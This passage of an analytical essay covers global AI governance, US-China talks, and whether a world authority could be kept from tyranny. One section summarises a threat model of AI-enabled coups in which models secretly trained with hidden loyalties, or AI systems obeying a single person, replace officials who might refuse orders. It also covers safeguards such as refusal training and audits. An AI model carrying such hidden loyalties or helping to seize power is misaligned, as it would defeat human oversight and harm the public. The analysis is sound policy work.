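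The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Chesterman describes a similar pattern in the earlier talks, where the governments most able to use such weapons were generally the least willing to accept even voluntary limits. In the payoff table, these are the states that gain most from a lead. The forum also decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

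### What China says it wants

Chinese officials present the talks with Washington as a supplement to the UN. In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI. He replied that China wanted the UN to be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") reports Xi's statement at the White House that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

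The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents a similar view at greater length. The conference is a Beijing-based organization, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. They argue that no single country can control risks that cross borders so easily, and that competing national and regional rules are making cooperation harder. They want a framework centred on the UN in which poorer countries have a real voice and equal access to the benefits of AI.

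The report rejects export controls as "zero-sum" thinking. It argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading, may damage the countries that impose them, and make others less willing to cooperate on safety. Bessent's view that China's chip industry is many years behind suggests that the controls have had some effect, although he had an interest in saying so. The point about cooperation is stronger, because a government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind will tend to see a proposed limit on AI as part of the same effort.

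China's position also has a weakness. A UN body needs to be able to check what its members are doing, and China won't accept intrusive inspection. Without inspection, a UN framework could still set standards, train officials and share research, but it could not reassure the United States that Chinese laboratories were holding back. American insistence on staying ahead doesn't reassure China either.

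### Many bodies and no architect

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks AI is unlikely to get one central authority, and that the existing mixture of institutions and rules deserves more attention. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), he treats this mixture as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping international bodies and rules with no single body in charge. UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics, the G7 and the OECD have AI principles, and arms negotiators discuss weapons in Geneva.

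Most of these rules are voluntary. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is an important exception. It obliges the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and it gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

Maas sees some advantages in this arrangement. Different bodies can experiment and learn from one another, as Ostrom's many centres can, and if one fails, the others need not. He is sceptical of banning particular techniques, since most have peaceful as well as military uses, and prefers rules about what a system can do. He offers ways to judge whether a mixture of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, but deliberately does not prescribe a particular mixture.

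The mixture also leaves out most of the world. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives outside the UN, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Companies can exploit these gaps by moving work to places with looser rules.

Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, makes a broader objection in his October 2026 review of the book. He argues that showing humanity needs better governance does not show that anyone with power has a reason to create it. In the book's 600 pages, he found the word "we" more than 400 times, in sentences about what "we" should do, but no mention of an architect. States control markets and chip exports, but private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact,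 they committed themselves to making their laws respect human rights but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

The same objection largely applies to Dror, who often wrote as if humanity could act as one. But Chesterman may make the firms sound more independent than they are. A company with its staff, offices and data centres in California has to obey American law, and his example of export controls shows that Washington can deny the most advanced chips to firms abroad. He also notes that the Trump administration dropped a broader Biden rule on AI exports and made its own safety checks voluntary. This suggests that governments have more power over AI firms than they choose to use. The payoff table may explain why, since a government that fears falling behind its rivals has little wish to slow its own firms.

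### From talks to binding rules

Nobody has a reliable count of how often talks of this kind lead to binding rules. Some have, usually after many years.

| Voluntary beginning | Binding result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948 | Two covenants adopted in 1966 | 18 years |
| Procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 9 years |
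| Principles on forests, 1992 | None | 34 years so far |
| UN norms for states' conduct in cyberspace, 2015 | None | 11 years so far |

Chesterman argues that a voluntary beginning is not necessarily bad, because human rights law grew from broad commitments that deepened later. But human rights law took eighteen years to produce binding covenants, which is a long time for a technology whose abilities double within months. If Hoffman and colleagues are right, making a rule binding also does little by itself, because treaties without enforcement, including the human rights covenants, have mostly failed to have their intended effect.

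In 1995, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons adopted a binding ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had come to depend on them. Its members could not agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines, which many armies already used. Sympathetic governments negotiated one outside the forum in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Autonomous weapons are now more like landmines than blinding lasers, since Ukraine already uses them against Russia and many governments quietly tolerate this. A binding treaty is possible, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay outside it.

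Talks between two rivals can move faster when each can check on the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. By then, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without permission. American and Chinese negotiators have no equivalent way to check on AI. Until engineers can verify what a data centre is doing without exposing the models inside it, the most either government can safely promise is probably to warn the other, compare tests and keep talking.

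## Whether powers strong enough to steer can be kept in check

If a world authority could inspect any laboratory or data centre, rival states would not have to trust one another, but the authority would also be very hard to resist. Police who can find one person in a million assembling a pathogen can also find the few hundred organizing a protest, and a force that can disarm any state can stop any state from leaving. Nobody could flee a global tyranny, as people sometimes can a national one. More than 2.5 million East Germans, for example, moved to the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

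### What has ended past tyrannies

*The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), argued that a world government could make tyranny last by removing the things that have brought it down before. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan begins by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi Germany fell after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Chinese people resumed fairly normal lives after Mao died. If such regimes always decay, they are no danger to the distant future, but Caplan asks whether these ones were merely unlucky.

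Caplan's answer centres on succession. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but he argues that the Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders were less committed than the old ones. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he attributes this largely to news of how people lived in freer countries. A regime could keep such news from its future leaders, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma". A world government would not face it, because it would have no rivals.

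| What has weakened tyrannies | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by other states | Nazi Germany, 1945 | World government, or one state with a decisive lead in AI |
| Less committed successors | The Soviet Union after Stalin | Longer lives for rulers, or reliable tests of loyalty |
| Comparison with freer countries | Soviet leaders in the 1980s | A world with no freer countries left |
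| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Moscow, August 1991 | Surveillance and automated weapons |

Caplan later wrote on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to hold on to power. That can't be the whole explanation, because ruthless leaders still needed people to obey them. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take power back by force, but the troops they sent to Moscow did not storm the Russian parliament.

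The totalitarian dilemma doesn't always end a regime. In North Korea, the Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions, by keeping out foreign news and accepting poverty. However, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post objected that a world ruler would have no foreign enemy, the usual excuse for extraordinary powers. This might make the powers harder to obtain, but a ruler who already had them could blame an enemy at home.

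### A single point of failure

Bostrom, who co-edited the book that contains Caplan's chapter, lists similar dangers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority impose its views on people whom anonymity now protects, and people who believed they were always on record might become timid and conventional. A global authority would be further from the people it governed than national governments are, so it might seem less legitimate and drift from the public interest.

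The most serious danger he lists is a "single point of failure". A harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better alternative.

Suppose any government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny each decade, and a tyranny with free neighbours has a 10 per cent chance of ending each decade. In a world of 200 independent countries, about 18 would be tyrannies at any time, and the rest could shelter refugees and show what life was like elsewhere. A single world government with the same 1 per cent risk would have a 63 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a thousand years, and it would remain one if tyrannies end only through outside pressure.

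Bostrom replies that building a surveillance system could still reduce the risk of tyranny, if building it carefully in calm times kept a government from putting together a worse one during a crisis. He adds that even a net increase in the risk might be worth accepting. Both claims could be true, but he doesn't estimate how likely either is.

### Rulers who no longer need followers

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, tax collectors and prison guards, who can refuse to follow orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this check on rulers' power may disappear once AI can do these jobs.

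Suppose a coup requires 1,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three main routes to such a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty could spread if that model helped build later ones or the armed forces adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

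Under the proposed safeguards, developers would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and independent auditors would check them for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person could command a large part of it. Legislatures, courts and other independent bodies would also be able to use the strongest systems, so that no small group had exclusive access to them.

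Nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way, so the case rests on the history of earlier coups and on what AI may soon be able to do. The safeguards also depend on presidents and chief executives agreeing to limit their own power, and they conflict with some measures against other dangers. For example, restricting the strongest models to a few trusted organizations makes it harder for a fanatic to make a pathogen but easier for those organizations to seize power. Giving courts and legislatures access as well is a sensible compromise, since it adds hundreds of users instead of millions.

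80,000 Hours suggests that AI could also solve the problem of succession. A dictator could direct a system to pursue the same aims after the dictator's death, and use many copies and error-correcting software to keep those aims from changing. This assumes that engineers can give an AI aims and be sure it will keep them, which nobody can do reliably today. The arrangement would also be harder to maintain if society changed, because someone would have to decide how the dead ruler's instructions applied to new circumstances.

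### Whether states are the greater danger

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats powerful states as themselves a leading source of catastrophe. It notes that no private group has come near killing 15 per cent of the world's people, Bostrom's threshold, while the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent. It also cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in four years, and estimates that communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed more than 100 million people, which is at the high end of historians' figures. A world government might prevent wars of conquest, but most victims of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot were killed by their own governments.

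This record is a less reliable guide to the future than it seems, because states have had armies for thousands of years, while private groups have never had the means to kill hundreds of millions of people. Bostrom hypothesizes that technology may give private groups those means.

The essay's second argument is about incentives. An authority that had to prevent catastrophe for centuries would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats for its failures and hold back even harmless technologies if they might enrich a rival group. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom accepts part of this when he suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter states from rearming.

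A world government might also be easier for interest groups to exploit. In a country of 10 million people, a subsidy of $8 billion would cost each person $800, enough to provoke a campaign against it. Spread over 8 billion people, it would cost each person $1, and hardly anyone would bother to object.

Commenters replied that the essay attacks a broader claim than Bostrom makes. One pointed out that strict global rules on particular technologies don't require a global government. Another thought that humanity might need unusually strong surveillance only during a dangerous period, and only for certain activities. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote the essay, admitted to some loose wording but answered that temporary powers are safe only if people have a reliable way to take them back. That applies to narrow powers too, so safeguards have to provide such a way.

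### Safeguards that held and safeguards that failed

Dror relied on a council of eminent people and a constitutional court to check his Global Authority. The independence of such bodies depends on who appoints their members. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It changed how judges were appointed to the constitutional court, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and within three years had chosen most of them. The court remained, but as a much weaker check on the government. Dror's scheme would be more vulnerable to this, because he also wanted political leaders with unusual strength of will.

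Bostrom proposes a technical version of the same idea, which he calls "structured transparency". A surveillance system would work only with permission from several independent bodies, and it would show officials only the information they needed. Suppose there are five such bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of failing to respond in an emergency.

| Permission needed from | Chance that corrupt bodies alone could approve abuse | Chance that the system fails in an emergency |
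|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 41% | Almost zero |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

A majority rule works well here only because the five bodies fail independently. If one party appoints them all, as one party did with most of Hungary's judges, having five is little safer than having one.

A second safeguard is to limit the powers to a short list of harms that nearly everyone condemns, but officials still have to interpret the list. After the attacks of September 2001, the American Congress made it easier for the government to demand business records for investigations of terrorism and espionage. From 2006 a secret court allowed the government to use this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some of them might be relevant. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme.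 In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the programme.

Rules that list physical things are harder to stretch than rules that list purposes. A rule against "extremism" gives officials a great deal of room for interpretation, while a rule that companies must screen orders for smallpox DNA gives them little.

Inspectors can also monitor facilities instead of people, which would be much less useful to a would-be tyrant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors visit weapons stores and chemical plants but do not monitor chemists' private lives. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But members can hide weapons by not declaring them. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but UN investigators concluded that its government used sarin again in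 2017.

Inspecting facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to check on nuclear material, also works only where a weapon needs a recognizable facility. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used its own compound to make the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet taken effect, but even if it had, inspectors would have had no reason to inspect a religious commune.

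An expiry date forces a government to ask again if it wants to keep its emergency powers. In 1939 the British Parliament passed an act that let ministers make emergency regulations, but the act would lapse after a year unless Parliament extended it. One regulation let ministers detain people without trial, and in 1940 they held more than a thousand. They released most of the detainees as the danger of invasion passed, and revoked the regulation in May 1945, within days of victory in Europe.

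Egypt's emergency law also had expiry dates. The government imposed it after President Sadat was assassinated in 1981, and parliament kept renewing it until it lapsed in 2012, after an uprising had removed Sadat's successor. The wording of the two laws mattered less than whether parliament would defy the government. British MPs had helped force out a prime minister in 1940, while Egypt's parliament rarely refused the president anything.

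Courts can fail to check a government during an emergency. In 1976, during a national emergency declared by Indira Gandhi's government, India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that people detained without trial could not ask a court to release them. Voters removed Gandhi in an election she called in 1977, and the emergency ended. Dror's Global Authority would have no electorate that could vote it out.

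### State and society growing together

These cases fit an argument in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the political scientist James Robinson and Daron Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the model of delayed adoption. In their view, liberty depends on a balance between a capable state and a society organized well enough to control it. A state much stronger than society becomes despotic, but if society is much stronger, nobody can keep order or protect the weak from their neighbours. A country can stay in the "corridor" between these dangers only if state and society keep pace with each other.

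One of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples is Sweden, where the government took on far more responsibility for jobs and welfare in the 1930s by bargaining with farmers, unions and employers who remained strong enough to resist it. Hayek warned in 1944 that expanding the state's economic role in this way could lead to serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson think he overlooked that society could grow stronger at the same time. They contrast Sweden with Weimar Germany, which had plenty of parties, unions and clubs, but many of these wanted to destroy their opponents more than they wanted to control the state together.

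Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with histories of many countries, but it is easier to tell that a country was in the corridor afterwards than at the time. A useful lesson from the theory is still that countries should strengthen legislatures, courts, the press and unions whenever a government gets new powers. A phase jump would make this difficult, because a government could buy an AI surveillance system in a year or two, while Swedish unions and farmers' associations took decades to become strong.

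The theory gives even less reason for optimism about global authority, because no world society exists that could keep up with a world state. There are international charities and campaigns, but no global parties and no union that could call a strike against a global police force. National governments would therefore have to restrain a stronger global authority, and to do so they would need to keep enough money and force to disobey it. But a government able to disobey could also break the rules, which is the problem the authority was supposed to solve.

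### How the verdict depends on the odds

Whether the protection is worth the risk depends on several numbers that nobody knows well. Caplan, one of the few people to have estimated the chance of lasting tyranny, gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. According to 80,000 Hours, he put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

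The charity's own rough estimate is 0.3 per cent over about a century. This comes from multiplying a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will try, and a 5 per cent chance that they will succeed. If the risk were the same in every century, it would add up to about 3 per cent over ten centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

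Suppose a world authority would remove a share r of the risk of catastrophe p, and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from t₀ to t₁. If C is the harm from a catastrophe and T the harm from a tyranny, the authority is worth having when

r × p × C > (t₁ − t₀) × T.

In the table, both harms are set at 100, and the authority is assumed to remove 80 per cent of the risk of catastrophe over a thousand years. The chance of tyranny is Caplan's 0.1 per cent without the authority and his 25 per cent with it, or an invented 5 per cent if the authority has better safeguards.

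| Chance of catastrophe without the authority | Expected loss without it | With it, if tyranny has a 5% chance | With it, if tyranny has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 5.2 | 25.2 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| 40% | 40.1 | 13.0 | 33.0 |

If the chance of tyranny is 5 per cent, the authority is worth having when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 6 per cent. If the chance of tyranny is 25 per cent, the threshold rises to 31 per cent. In either case, people who think the world is only slightly vulnerable should reject the authority, while those who expect Bostrom's hypothesis to prove true should accept it. Between the two thresholds, the decision depends on how good the safeguards against tyranny are.

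In a passage from the chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan asks people who want countries to unite against global threats to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". But his 25 per cent covers every way the number of countries could fall to one, including conquest by a dictator. If free countries created an authority by treaty and limited its powers, it would probably be less dangerous. Caplan also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

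The result also depends on how bad each disaster would be. If lasting tyranny were three times as bad as the catastrophe, the lower threshold would rise from 6 to 18 per cent and the higher one from 31 to 93 per cent.

The result reverses when the threat is extinction. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity could last a million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would blight only a thousandth of that future. On these figures, an authority that raised the chance of such a tyranny by 25 percentage points would be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by just 0.025 points. The argument no longer holds if the tyranny never ends, or if civilization would recover from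 the catastrophe, as it might after losing 15 per cent of the world's people.

Narrow powers are much easier to justify. Suppose that inspecting DNA suppliers and high-risk laboratories removed only 30 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, but raised the chance of lasting tyranny by only 0.1 percentage points. If the two outcomes were equally bad, inspection would be worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeded a third of 1 per cent. Inspection would not catch someone who could make a lethal pathogen at home with ordinary equipment. If that ever became easy, governments would face the much worse odds in the table.
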